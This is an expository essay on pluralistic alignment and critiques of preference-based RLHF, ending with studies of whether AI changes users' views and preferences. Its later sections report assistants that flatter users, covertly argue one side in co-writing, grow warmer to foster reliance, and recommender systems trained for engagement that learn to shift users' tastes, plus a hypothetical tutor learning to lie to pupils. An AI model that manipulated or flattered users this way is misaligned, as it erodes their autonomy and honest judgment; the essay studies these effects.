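| Nash learning from human feedback | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Any method, with one pick per person | At least about k/2 | At least about k/2 |

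With k = 10, the unavoidable factor is about 5, and the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is about 25. With k = 2, these bounds fall to about 1.3 and 1.7. Labelers who choose less reliably reveal more about how strongly they prefer an answer, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over the smaller range and the share of picks follows average utility more closely. A company that trained its labelers to pick their favourite every time could therefore learn less about the strength of their preferences.

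The exponential bound comes from a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model can give. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three answers, a, b and c. With k = 10, almost everybody values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but one person in 5,000 values only b, at 1. The developer samples c about 25,000 times as often as a or b, so the scores of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c. Both nearly always lose, but b loses slightly less often because of the few people who value it.

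The starting model almost never gives c, and the KL limit prevents training from making c much more likely, so nearly all of the trained model's answers must be a or b. RLHF puts almost all the probability on b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, about 500 times lower than a's utility of about 0.1. In this case, a tiny minority has overruled almost everyone. This factor has no upper limit if the developer also chooses the two answers in each pair in certain correlated ways.

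Developers often sample the answers for comparison from the starting model, which would remove the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how much distortion RLHF produces in that case. Their lower bound of about k without a KL limit still applies, but the factor of 500 is a warning about an unusual design and doesn't estimate the distortion in deployed chatbots.

Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other model within the same KL limit, rather than fitting a score to each answer. No method can guarantee lower distortion than Nash learning if each person supplies one pick, but Nash learning doesn't necessarily preserve disagreement. In the two-recipe example, without a KL limit, it gives the meat recipe every time, because that recipe wins 57% of comparisons.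 The average utility is 1.8, slightly worse than RLHF's 1.9. Adding the clumsy recipe C would not affect its choice, so Nash learning removes one arbitrary influence, but it still gives the vegetarians nothing they can eat.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways in which a model could do better:

- An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
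- A *steerable* model answers from a particular perspective on request, such as that of a culture, a school of thought or a set of values. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts personalisation as a form of steering, towards one user's values.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

For the dinner recipe, an Overton-pluralistic chatbot would offer both recipes. A steerable one would give the vegetarian recipe to anyone who said they were vegetarian. A distributional one would give the meat recipe 60% of the time and the vegetarian one 40% of the time. Using the same utilities as before, and ignoring the effort of reading two recipes or answering a question about diet, these policies compare as follows:

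| What the chatbot does | Average utility | Meat eaters get a meat recipe | Vegetarians get a vegetarian recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with β = 0.1 | 1.9 | 95% | 5% |
| Gives recipes in proportion | 2.7 | 60% | 40% |
| Always gives the vegetarian recipe | 4.0 | 0% | 100% |
| Offers both, or asks about diet | 5.8 | 100% | 100% |

The average of 4 was therefore the best achievable only for a chatbot that gives everyone the same single recipe. Offering both recipes or asking first does better because the two groups don't have to eat the same dinner. Answering in proportion does much worse because it often gives people the wrong recipe.

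Distributional pluralism is also useful for simulating a population, for instance to try out a survey before sending it to people, as Sorensen and colleagues recommend. In a hypothetical example from Slocum and colleagues, people are asked how best to reduce income inequality, and 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income, and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A social scientist using a model to stand in for these people would want its answers to match those shares. If the fitted scores reproduced the shares, sharpening at β = 0.1 would make the model answer "a higher minimum wage" more than 99.99% of the time.

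A student who asks the same question only once cannot tell that people disagree if the model picks one of the four policies at random. An answer that explains all four would be more useful, even if every student got the same answer. So sharpening does not always narrow what people read. If 60% of labelers prefer a balanced answer to a one-sided one, sharpening makes the model give the balanced answer 98% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues accept that RLHF may encourage Overton pluralism to the extent that users like it, but note that people also tend to prefer assertive answers, which could discourage it.

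No model can satisfy all three definitions on every question, because a model that always presents both recipes cannot also give the meat recipe alone 60% of the time. When a user steers a model by asking for an answer from the perspective of a religion or nationality, the model may reply with a stereotype that many members of the group would reject. Sorensen and colleagues warn of this flattening, which would erase disagreement within each group, the same loss that pluralists object to in the population as a whole.

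### Questions with right answers

Suppose someone asks whether dried kidney beans need boiling before they go into a slow cooker. They do, because undercooked kidney beans are poisonous. If 60% of labelers pick the correct answer and 40% pick the wrong one, a model that answered in proportion would give dangerous advice 40% of the time. After sharpening at β = 0.1, it answers correctly 98% of the time. The formula is the same as in the recipe example, but here sharpening cancels out individual mistakes, as a majority vote would.

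Slocum and colleagues concede this point. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in their training data, and they cite work that attributes much of this disagreement to random error. Consistent with this, they found that some sharpening helped and that their method worked best between ordinary training and fully proportional answers. But if 60% of labelers share the misconception about the beans, the model repeats it 98% of the time.

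Pluralists thus need a way to separate questions of fact from questions on which people can reasonably differ. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if evidence settles the matter or if the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. These definitions give too much authority to popular opinion. An overwhelming majority can be wrong, and the false belief that slow cookers make beans safe would count as reasonable if 40% of people held it.

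Their definition allows a developer to add further restrictions, for safety for example, and they suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has. A chatbot could mention that many people skip the boiling and explain why this is dangerous. The developer still has to judge when the evidence is strong enough to settle a question. On minimum wages, for example, people disagree partly about what is fair and partly about how employment changes, and evidence can help only with the disagreement about employment.

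### When the system has to choose

A chatbot can offer two recipes, but an AI agent that orders the ingredients for dinner has to choose one. The agent can ask about diet, but few people want to answer a questionnaire before every small task, so it needs a default for anything it doesn't ask about.

Proportional answers are a poor default. Suppose the meat eaters and the vegetarians now care equally about getting their preferred dinner. An agent that always buys meat satisfies 60% of its users. One that buys meat 60% of the time satisfies 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of them on average. The second agent is fairer to the vegetarians, who get what they want 40% of the time instead of never, but it gives people with identical requests different dinners by chance. That randomness may be acceptable for dinner, but it would be hard to defend in a system that recommended medical treatment.

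For some requests, answering in proportion to the population's views would be indefensible. If 5% of a population would help a stranger track down an ex-partner who was hiding from them, a fully distributional model would help one time in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that proportional answers would include harmful ones, and suggest first excluding answers outside the reasonable range. But deciding what to exclude means settling a disagreement on everyone's behalf, and people whose answers are excluded may object as strongly as the vegetarians did.

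A developer who has to choose can at least do so openly. Sorensen and colleagues describe a "jury" approach that estimates a separate score function for each person and then combines the scores by a stated rule. The rule may maximise the average, protect whoever is worst off, or do something in between. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which one answer is worth 2 to everybody, while another is worth 3 to half of the population and 1 to the other half. Both answers average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's utilities ranks the first higher, since 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

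The jury approach also ends in a single objective, so pluralists cannot object to RLHF merely for using one. Their better objection is that RLHF combines people's preferences by a rule that its developers may never have considered. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* argues that every method of learning from preferences contains such a rule, whether or not anybody chose it. With a jury, the developer keeps people's scores separate until the last step, so a critic can see who lost and propose a different rule. This requires much more data about each person, and it does not solve the problem of putting everybody's utilities on a common scale.

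The developer must also decide whose preferences to include. A survey may find that most people want meat in one country but not in another. Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT should represent, but leave the question open.

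## The view that preferences are the wrong target

The critics discussed so far still want AI systems to serve people's preferences, but they want developers to allow for preferences that change, to find the preferences people endorse, or to keep different people's preferences separate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think preferences are the wrong target, however well a developer models them. In their view, people construct preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what someone cares about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each AI system should meet standards suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

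### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use the word *preferentist* for a cluster of four theses:

1. People behave roughly as if they were maximising a utility function that represents their preferences.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
3. To align an AI system with one person, a developer should make it satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
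4. To align it with many people, a developer should make it satisfy their combined preferences as far as possible.

Most approaches to alignment assume at least two of these, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject all four.

One argument against describing people as utility maximisers is that people cannot compare some options. A woman may have to choose between staying in a democracy where she risks poverty and moving to a secure country without political freedom. She may prefer neither without liking them equally. If she did like them equally, an extra $100 for moving would make her prefer to move, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function has to give the two options either different numbers or the same number, so it cannot represent her situation.

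A person's choices also don't show what kind of mistakes she makes. The same behaviour could in principle come from someone trying to get what she likes or from someone with the opposite tastes trying to frustrate them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, so that a choice made after long thought counts for more than a hasty one. They would also model the reasons behind a choice, with a person judging the options by each of several values, then weighing those values against one another where she can, before deciding.

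The usual argument that a rational agent must be able to rank everything is a "money pump". Suppose a student has a place to study music and no preference between that and a place to study engineering. She swaps music for engineering, then pays $50 to swap back. Each swap seemed acceptable, but she ends up where she started with $50 less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Thornley, that she can avoid the loss without ranking music against engineering, as long as she never accepts an option worse than one she has already turned down. If this is right, a designer can reject Harsanyi's premise that the AI system's own preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. The axioms also don't determine which goals are worth having, so a perfectly coherent system could pursue terrible ones.

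Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject matching one person's preferences as the target of alignment, partly because preferences change and partly because people form many of them in response to others. A parent's concern for a child and a preference instilled by an oppressive custom both come from outside the individual, and matching preferences alone gives no basis for treating them differently.

A further problem with adding up many people's answers is that the total depends on what the developer asked. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that generates copyrighted short stories, but their enjoyment doesn't settle whether the chatbot should copy the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might have a veto. They also doubt that anybody could build a single system to serve all of humanity's preferences. The calculation would be intractable, no developer has an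 incentive to be that impartial, and the likely result would be a system that imposed its creators' values.

### What a tutor should do

Labelers often already judge answers by the standards of a role. If a developer asks which answer follows the instructions better, or which is less harmful, labelers judge that rather than which answer they would enjoy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that companies using RLHF already train systems towards standards for assistants, but misdescribe this as learning preferences.

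They sketch what a good general-purpose assistant would do. It would not assume it knows for certain what someone wants. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and let a person's values develop without manipulating them. It would also refuse to help its user harm other people.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a student who asks an AI system for the answers to a take-home exam. The case shows why the system's role matters. Suppose the system is a maths tutor and the student is called Maya. The tutor could give her the answers, refuse, or explain the method using a different problem. If most pupils rate full answers highest, a reward model fitted to their ratings favours giving them. Asking what Maya endorses on reflection may not help either, because she may have calmly decided that she will never use maths again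 and only wants to pass.

Including everybody affected does not reliably solve the problem. Suppose the answers are worth 10 units to Maya, and her cheating costs each of her classmates 0.3 units. In a class of 30, the total is 10 − 29 × 0.3 = 1.3, so a system that maximises the sum gives her the answers. In a class of 35, the total is 10 − 34 × 0.3 = −0.2, so it doesn't. A norm that tutors do not sit their pupils' exams rules out giving her the answers in both classes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour norms that a developer could justify to each person affected, and Maya's classmates could reasonably reject a rule that let her hand in the tutor's work as her own. A defender of the sum could add the damage that widespread cheating does, and might well reach the same conclusion, but the norm doesn't depend on that calculation.

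The norm also determines how the developer should interpret Maya's feedback. A low rating may show that an explanation was unclear, but it is no reason to give her the answers next time. If her teacher asks the same question to prepare a marking guide, the tutor should give the full solution. The tutor can still follow Maya's preferences about pace, examples and bluntness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list maths homework among the narrow tasks for which a single score is acceptable, because people know how to trade correctness against length. Once the norm has defined the tutor's task, the developer can use a score to compare ways of doing it.

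A score that covers several tasks creates a new risk that the system will steer people towards the tasks that score highest. Suppose a tutor earns 9 points for each algebra session and 6 for each geometry session. If training rewards the total points over a term, the tutor has an incentive to steer Maya towards algebra, whatever she needs to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a system that can compare two courses of action only if they involve the same tasks at the same times. It would try to teach each subject well but have no preference about which subject she chose. They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer this at scale.

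Different roles can call for different norms even when people work side by side. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of nurses, whose training may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for patients, and physicians, who may focus more on diagnosis and treatment. Pooling the two groups' judgments for a hospital's AI system could obscure that difference.

### Giving values a structure

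Edelman and colleagues think that telling the model to be a good tutor is too vague, since an instruction to be helpful could support any of the three responses to Maya. If nothing specifies how helpfulness relates to learning and honesty, the model may interpret helpfulness differently each time, and developers will struggle to find the cause of a bad answer.

They propose "thick models of value" instead. Philosophers call "good" a thin concept because it evaluates a thing but barely describes it, and they call "honest" and "cruel" thick because those words do both. A thick model records some of a value's structure, such as what the value is about, what justifies it and how it supports other values. The developer restricts what can count as a value but leaves people free to hold different ones. A model might keep Maya's wish to follow an argument for herself but exclude her wish for a high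 grade, because she wants the grade only for what it will get her.

Klingefjord and colleagues have tried one version, called moral graph elicitation. A chatbot interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A participant may first cite the Bible against abortion, then mention whether the girl can consult mentors she trusts when asked what they would pay attention to. The chatbot records that consideration and filters out slogans. Participants then judge whether someone in the girl's situation would become wiser by following one value rather than another, and an algorithm uses these judgments to find the values the group considers wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

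This is encouraging, but a procedure that people consider fair may not lead a chatbot to give better advice, and the method stops before any advice is written. The filter is also open to dispute, because for some believers obedience to scripture is the value itself, and replacing it with a concern for trusted mentors changes what they said. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical.

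Their proposal extends to institutions because a well-designed tutor can still serve a bad goal. A school may need higher test scores, and a software company may need more daily users. Each would replace Maya's wish to understand with a number that is easier to report. They suggest, as one remedy, an intermediary that bargains for thousands of users and pays companies according to how much their products improve those users' lives, judged by the users' own values. They do not settle how to measure these benefits without encouraging companies to manipulate the measure.

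### A floor beneath people's preferences

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that even coherent and widely shared preferences can be bad for a society. They cite estimates that about 30% of adults worldwide believe a child needs physical punishment to be raised properly. They also cite the World Values Survey, in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe is never justifiable. An AI system that followed such views would help preserve these practices. They also report that about nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. This evidence is weaker because it describes how hiring works, not how respondents want it to work.

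They propose instead a "non-negotiable floor". The system's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem. Factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness limit how it may do so, and if no answer satisfies all three, it refuses. Above the floor, they would let systems adapt to local language and customs, and to real trade-offs such as economic growth against conservation.

Pupils may practise more if the tutor tells them they are more talented than they are. If a developer made better exam results the only training objective, the tutor could learn to tell this lie. Kazeev and Phan exclude the lie however much it would improve results, because they treat honesty as a constraint that can't be traded against other benefits.

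Proponents of this view defend these standards as more than another set of preferences because each can be checked externally. Developers can compare a system's claims with the facts, its advice with the outcomes, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities. To assess lawfulness, they can check whether the system helps people get around rules that should apply equally to everyone.

But the floor doesn't clearly exclude everything Kazeev and Phan want excluded. They give caste segregation in marriage as an example of an unacceptable value. Where the law permits it, a system could help a family limit its search for a spouse to one caste without saying anything false, and it would be doing a competent job by the family's own goal. The objection to caste is moral and doesn't follow from tests of accuracy or competence. The floor also doesn't obviously settle Maya's case. Her goal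 is to pass, the answers would be correct, and the tutor would not be lying to her. A broad reading of lawfulness might rule out helping her deceive the school, but the norm for tutors rules it out directly.

### Axioms instead of observed choices

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) similarly prefer to fix standards beforehand, on statistical grounds. They call alignment *empirical* if its target is observed human behaviour and *prescriptive* if its target is a set of axioms chosen in advance. Many errors in observed behaviour do not shrink as the sample grows. If only confident pupils rate a tutor, or raters tend to pick whichever answer they see first, a million more ratings will contain the same distortion.

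Their main example of an axiom is transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers x to y and y to z should prefer x to z. People generally accept this rule but often break it, especially when they face many options. Rodemann and colleagues recommend a method that prevents such inconsistency. Once Maya says she prefers explanation x to y and y to z, the system infers that she prefers x to z without asking her.

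The axiom always makes the result consistent, but the result may not be what she thinks, because it can depend on the order of the questions. Suppose her choices are circular, so that she would pick x over y, y over z and z over x. If the system asks about x against y and then y against z, x comes top. If it asks about y against z and then z against x, y comes top. If it asks about z against x and then x against y, z comes top.

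Rodemann and colleagues also report a small test of two methods for choosing each next word in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One method scored higher, 87 to 83, on a metric that measures resemblance to human writing. The other scored higher, 90 to 82, on a metric defined in advance that measures coherence and variety. Human judges agreed with the second metric, finding the text from its higher-scoring method more coherent about two-thirds of the time. This is evidence against imitating human text, but it doesn't count much against asking people what they prefer, because the researchers used people's preferences to decide which metric was right.

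### Negotiating the norms or fixing them first

Kazeev and Phan agree with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that matching preferences is a mistake, but they object to negotiation as the remedy. If the parties hold values that violate the floor, they may negotiate an agreement that violates it too. Suppose parents at Maya's school commonly pay teachers for better grades. Parents, teachers and the software company might all agree that the tutor should help arrange the payments.

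Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have a reply, because they require an agreement to be fair as well as actual. They lean towards the demanding view that an agreement is fair only if nobody has reasonable grounds for rejecting it, and pupils whose families cannot pay clearly have such grounds. This answers the example, but only by limiting in advance what the negotiators may agree to. The two positions are then closer than they first seem, though Kazeev and Phan would forbid the payments even if nobody objected.

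A floor also leaves much to negotiate. Kazeev and Phan note that one could judge educational advice by later earnings, by independence or by its contribution to civic life. They would choose among these measures according to the user's goal or, where people dispute the goal, treat the choice as a legitimate trade-off. A school could therefore adopt the floor and still need teachers, parents and pupils to decide what the tutor is for.

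### When people dispute the norms

Norms also change, people disagree about them, and any procedure for choosing them has to consult somebody. Suppose 60% of teachers think a good tutor may show full solutions to a practice exam, and 40% disagree. The teachers are judging what good tutoring is rather than reporting their own tastes, but a single reward model fitted to their judgments can still turn a modest majority into near-certainty, as it did with the dinner recipes. The model also won't reflect later changes in their views until somebody collects new judgments.

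Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer several replies about disagreement. Each group can have its own system if that system hardly affects anyone else, so two schools could use different AI tutors for practice exams. Where systems do affect others, they hope the parties will at least agree on minimum safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on a common scale for everyone's preferences. Where no actual agreement covers a case, a system could follow the norms people would hypothetically agree to. But nobody can observe a hypothetical agreement, and Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition has the same weakness. Li adds that negotiation puts a burden on communities, and that those without good institutions for public discussion could end up with worse systems.

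Defenders of this view can best answer the charge of circularity by saying that preferences can be evidence without being the target. If pupils give a flattering tutor high ratings, a developer who aims to satisfy preferences has succeeded, but one who aims at good tutoring can call the ratings misleading and test whether the pupils can solve new problems unaided. People's preferences still influence the negotiation over what good tutoring is, but the negotiators have to offer reasons that others can accept. The two aims therefore differ, although somebody must still decide who takes part in the negotiation and when to reopen the question.

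Kazeev and Phan would publish each version of their floor with its rationale and let affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it. They concede that their defence of the floor comes from a particular cultural tradition. They also accept that how strictly a system enforces honesty will depend partly on what users tolerate, so even a floor with external checks would change over time.

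Edelman and colleagues give the most developed account of how to judge whether such a change is progress. A new value may improve on an old one by correcting an error or an omission. When two values conflict, as honesty and tact can, a broader value such as respect may explain when each should come first. A school that banned all AI help might decide that it had confused explanation with cheating and let the tutor explain. That is a reasoned correction, unlike giving in because pupils keep breaking the rule. But another school could drop the rule entirely and also claim to have corrected an error, saying that the exam tests a skill nobody needs any more. The two schools would then have to argue about what pupils should learn.

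## Evidence on whether preferences move, and whether AI moves them

Bob and Alice are invented, and real people may change less than they do, or for other reasons. Whether people's preferences change is a separate question from whether AI systems change them. Someone can change their mind every month without a chatbot's help, and a chatbot can keep someone attached to a view they would otherwise have dropped. To find out whether preferences change, researchers have to ask the same people the same question more than once, and to find out whether AI systems change them, they also need a comparison group.

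### The same question, asked again

For their kidney study, Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people to judge pairs of hypothetical patients in up to five sessions, about two days apart. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the years of life a transplant would add. Each session had 60 pairs and took about 22 minutes. The analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Of these, 132 finished all five, which took just over eight days on average.

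Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, so someone who finished all five sessions judged each of them ten times. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and the positions of the patients so that participants would not recognise the repeated pairs. Keswani and colleagues counted how often each person departed from their own more frequent answer to a pair. On average, people did so between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who tossed a coin every time would do so about 34% of the time over six judgments and 38% over ten. Participants were most consistent when one patient did better on seven of the eight facts, and less consistent when the advantages were more evenly divided.

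This figure pools repeats within a session with repeats on different days, so it doesn't separate changes of mind from momentary inconsistency. Suppose a participant picks patient A eight times out of ten. If she picked patient B twice in the last session, she may have changed her mind. If she picked B once in the first session and once in the fourth, she contradicted herself within minutes both times, so she was probably torn or not paying attention. The figure is 20% in both cases.

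A second measure is better at detecting movement over time. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate simple model to each person's answers from each session, then compared the predictions of each person's models for 10,000 random pairs of patients. The models tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart. Random mistakes alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since they would make the models disagree as much after two days as after eight. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explained very little of the disagreement.

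### Telling a change of mind from noise

Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistent answers were more than random noise. Participants contradicted themselves more often on pairs they found difficult, when they took more facts into account, and, to a lesser degree, when they took longer to answer.

The link between difficulty and switching answers is weaker evidence of changing preferences than it seems, because fixed preferences with some noise would also produce it. The researchers counted a pair as difficult for a person if the fitted scores of the two patients were close together. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone whose scores never change will still switch answers more often on such pairs.

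The researchers then split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

- 147 people had steady answers and steady models. They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them.
- 49 people had steady answers but changing models. They also came to rely on fewer facts.
- 55 people had unsteady answers but steady models. They kept weighing many facts and barely changed how they did it.
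- 153 people were unsteady on both measures. The weight they gave to each fact changed a lot between sessions, and they answered faster than the 55.

Each pattern has more than one explanation. People who narrow their attention to one or two facts may have worked out what matters to them, or they may be tired and want to finish. A developer should follow the change if they have worked out what matters and ignore it if they are tired. The 153 people may have been careless, or they may have treated every case on its own merits without trying to be consistent. Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices alone which explanations were right.

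People whose answers were unstable were also harder to predict. Models trained on one person's answers and tested on that person's other answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, though it did worse than the individual models for all four groups. Answers that vary are hard to predict whatever the cause, so these gaps don't show that anyone's preferences had moved.

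A better test is to train a model on one session and use it to predict later ones. In three of four such tests, the error rate for the 153 people who were unsteady on both measures rose with the number of questions since training, but only by a few percentage points. Over a week or so, a person's consistency mattered more to the error rate than the age of the data.

The participants were laypeople judging imaginary patients, and doctors with real patients might have more stable preferences. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. The study did not have participants use an AI assistant between sessions, so it tests whether preferences move but not whether AI moves them.

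### Opinions after a single session

Experiments on AI's influence have mostly measured opinions and beliefs, which are quicker to test than preferences. For example, whether social media is good for society depends partly on its effects, so someone can change their mind about it without wanting anything different for themselves.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a writing assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their text. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group, and that it is bad when helping the other. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable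 assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way. Both effects were small by researchers' usual standards, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread.

Even when the assistant argued against participants' own views, only 30% recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, and about 20% thought it had influenced them. The assistant also shifted what participants recalled, at the end, having believed before the task, by 14% of a standard deviation. A study therefore can't reliably measure influence by asking people afterwards whether their views have changed.

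Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, and his team have since repeated the result on other topics. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in March 2026, reports two experiments with 2,582 people, whose attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. The issues included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

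In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people debated online against another person or GPT-4, and some of these opponents received basic demographic facts about them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the result that GPT-4, when given these facts, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. This percentage excludes comparisons in which the two were equally persuasive, and corresponds to odds of about 1.8 to 1 in GPT-4's favour. It doesn't mean that GPT-4 changed the minds of 64.4% of its opponents, nor does it measure how far anyone moved. This experiment, too, measured opinions, specifically how far people agreed with the proposition under debate.

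Neither the writing task nor the debate shows how long the effect lasts. Tomašev and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Costello and colleagues, in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. This is the reverse of what happened to Bob.

### Preferences after weeks of use

Three recent trials lasted for weeks and measured how willing people are to take personal matters to an AI, which is closer to a preference.

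*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares people given an assistant that agreed with them, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no assistant. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal workings of a language model so that it behaved more warmly and did more to form a relationship with its user, or behaved more coldly and formally.

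| Trial | People and length | Preference measured | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Would choose AI to discuss personal issues | Personal or non-personal conversations | Up 11.6 points with personal topics, down 1.2 with non-personal ones |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 1,364 people, three weeks | Turning to AI or to close friends and family for advice | Agreeable or neutral assistant | Gap between the two sources 0.37 smaller on a 7-point scale |
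| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Intention to seek AI companionship in future | Warmer or colder assistant | 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale |

In the ChatGPT trial, participants said separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a human, so the two shares can add up to more than 100%. Over the month, the share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, and the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. These figures alone don't show that ChatGPT caused the change, since everybody in the trial used it. But Shi and colleagues also assigned conversation topics at random. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2% among people given personal topics and from 24.9% to 34.4% among those free to talk about anything, but went from 20.2% to 19.0% among those given non-personal topics. A general change in attitudes to AI that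 month should have affected all three groups.

These numbers may be biased by who left the study. The groups given personal and non-personal topics were already more than 11 points apart at the start, which is a lot for randomly formed groups of roughly 330 people. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis after dropouts and exclusions. If people who disliked discussing personal matters with ChatGPT were more likely to leave when assigned personal topics, those who stayed would have liked AI more from the start and perhaps warmed to it more easily. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preferences, but this doesn't replace the missing data from those who left.

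In their shorter experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then had a five-minute text conversation with a randomly assigned partner. Among those assigned to an AI, about 68% had preferred an AI before the conversation, and 70.1% chose one for next time. Among those assigned to a person, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Talking to an AI hardly changed the overall split, so the later gap between the groups came mainly from people who moved towards humans after talking to a stranger.

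People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive and less judgmental than they had expected, so they may have learned something about AI without wanting anything new. The person trying out desk layouts in Chan and colleagues' model learns in the same way.

Ibrahim and colleagues built all their assistants on GPT-4o and varied how they responded to people's views. Participants had 12 conversations about situations in which agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeable assistant became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They differed from people with the neutral assistant by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This difference appeared early and persisted through the three weeks of the study, though the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people.

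This trial had a group without an assistant, but that group can't show whether using any assistant changes where people seek advice. The weekly question was about the participant's assigned chatbot, which people in that group didn't have. The initial question was about AI chatbots in general, so it isn't a clean baseline either. The result compares an agreeable assistant with a neutral one, and both may have changed people's preferences.

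Kirk and colleagues tested five versions of their model, from very cold to very warm, in conversations of five to ten minutes every weekday for a month. They measured people's interest in AI companionship before and after. Interest ended 7.5 points higher among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed politics. Warmth had a separate effect, which was largest for the moderately warm version, while the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 fell between the unaltered model and the moderately warm one in warmth.

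A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered the same questions a month later. There was no detectable difference in interest in AI companionship between those who had talked to a warm assistant and those who had talked to a cold one. So a single conversation seems to have no lasting effect on this preference, although in Costello and colleagues' study a single conversation changed a belief for two months.

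The same trial also gives clear evidence that preferences change during use. After the first conversation, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warmer versions and grown to like the colder ones. RLHF usually collects ratings of single answers or short exchanges. A reward model fitted to these first impressions, even if they were all honest, would overestimate how much people enjoy a warm manner a month later.

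The trials give reasonable evidence that an assistant's behavior and the topics people discuss with it can change how willing they are to confide in an AI. They provide much less evidence about the changes that most worry Carroll and colleagues. People's liking for chatbots is easy to ask about and may change quickly with use. Their ambitions or religion would probably take longer to change, and none of the three trials reports a change in either.

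### Whether training rewards influence

In these trials, researchers decided how the assistants would behave. The further claim in the argument about Bob is that a system trained to increase its reward could learn how to influence people without anybody intending it. Researchers have tested this mainly on simulated people.

In 2022, Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell trained recommender systems on simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what they saw. As in Bob's case, training for long-run engagement led the systems to shift users' tastes. To counter this, the researchers trained a model on records of past use to predict how people's tastes would move under a new recommender. They then applied the natural-shifts rule by penalising the recommender for moving tastes away from where they would have gone without it. In simulation, the penalty reduced unwanted shifts while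 the system still kept users engaged.

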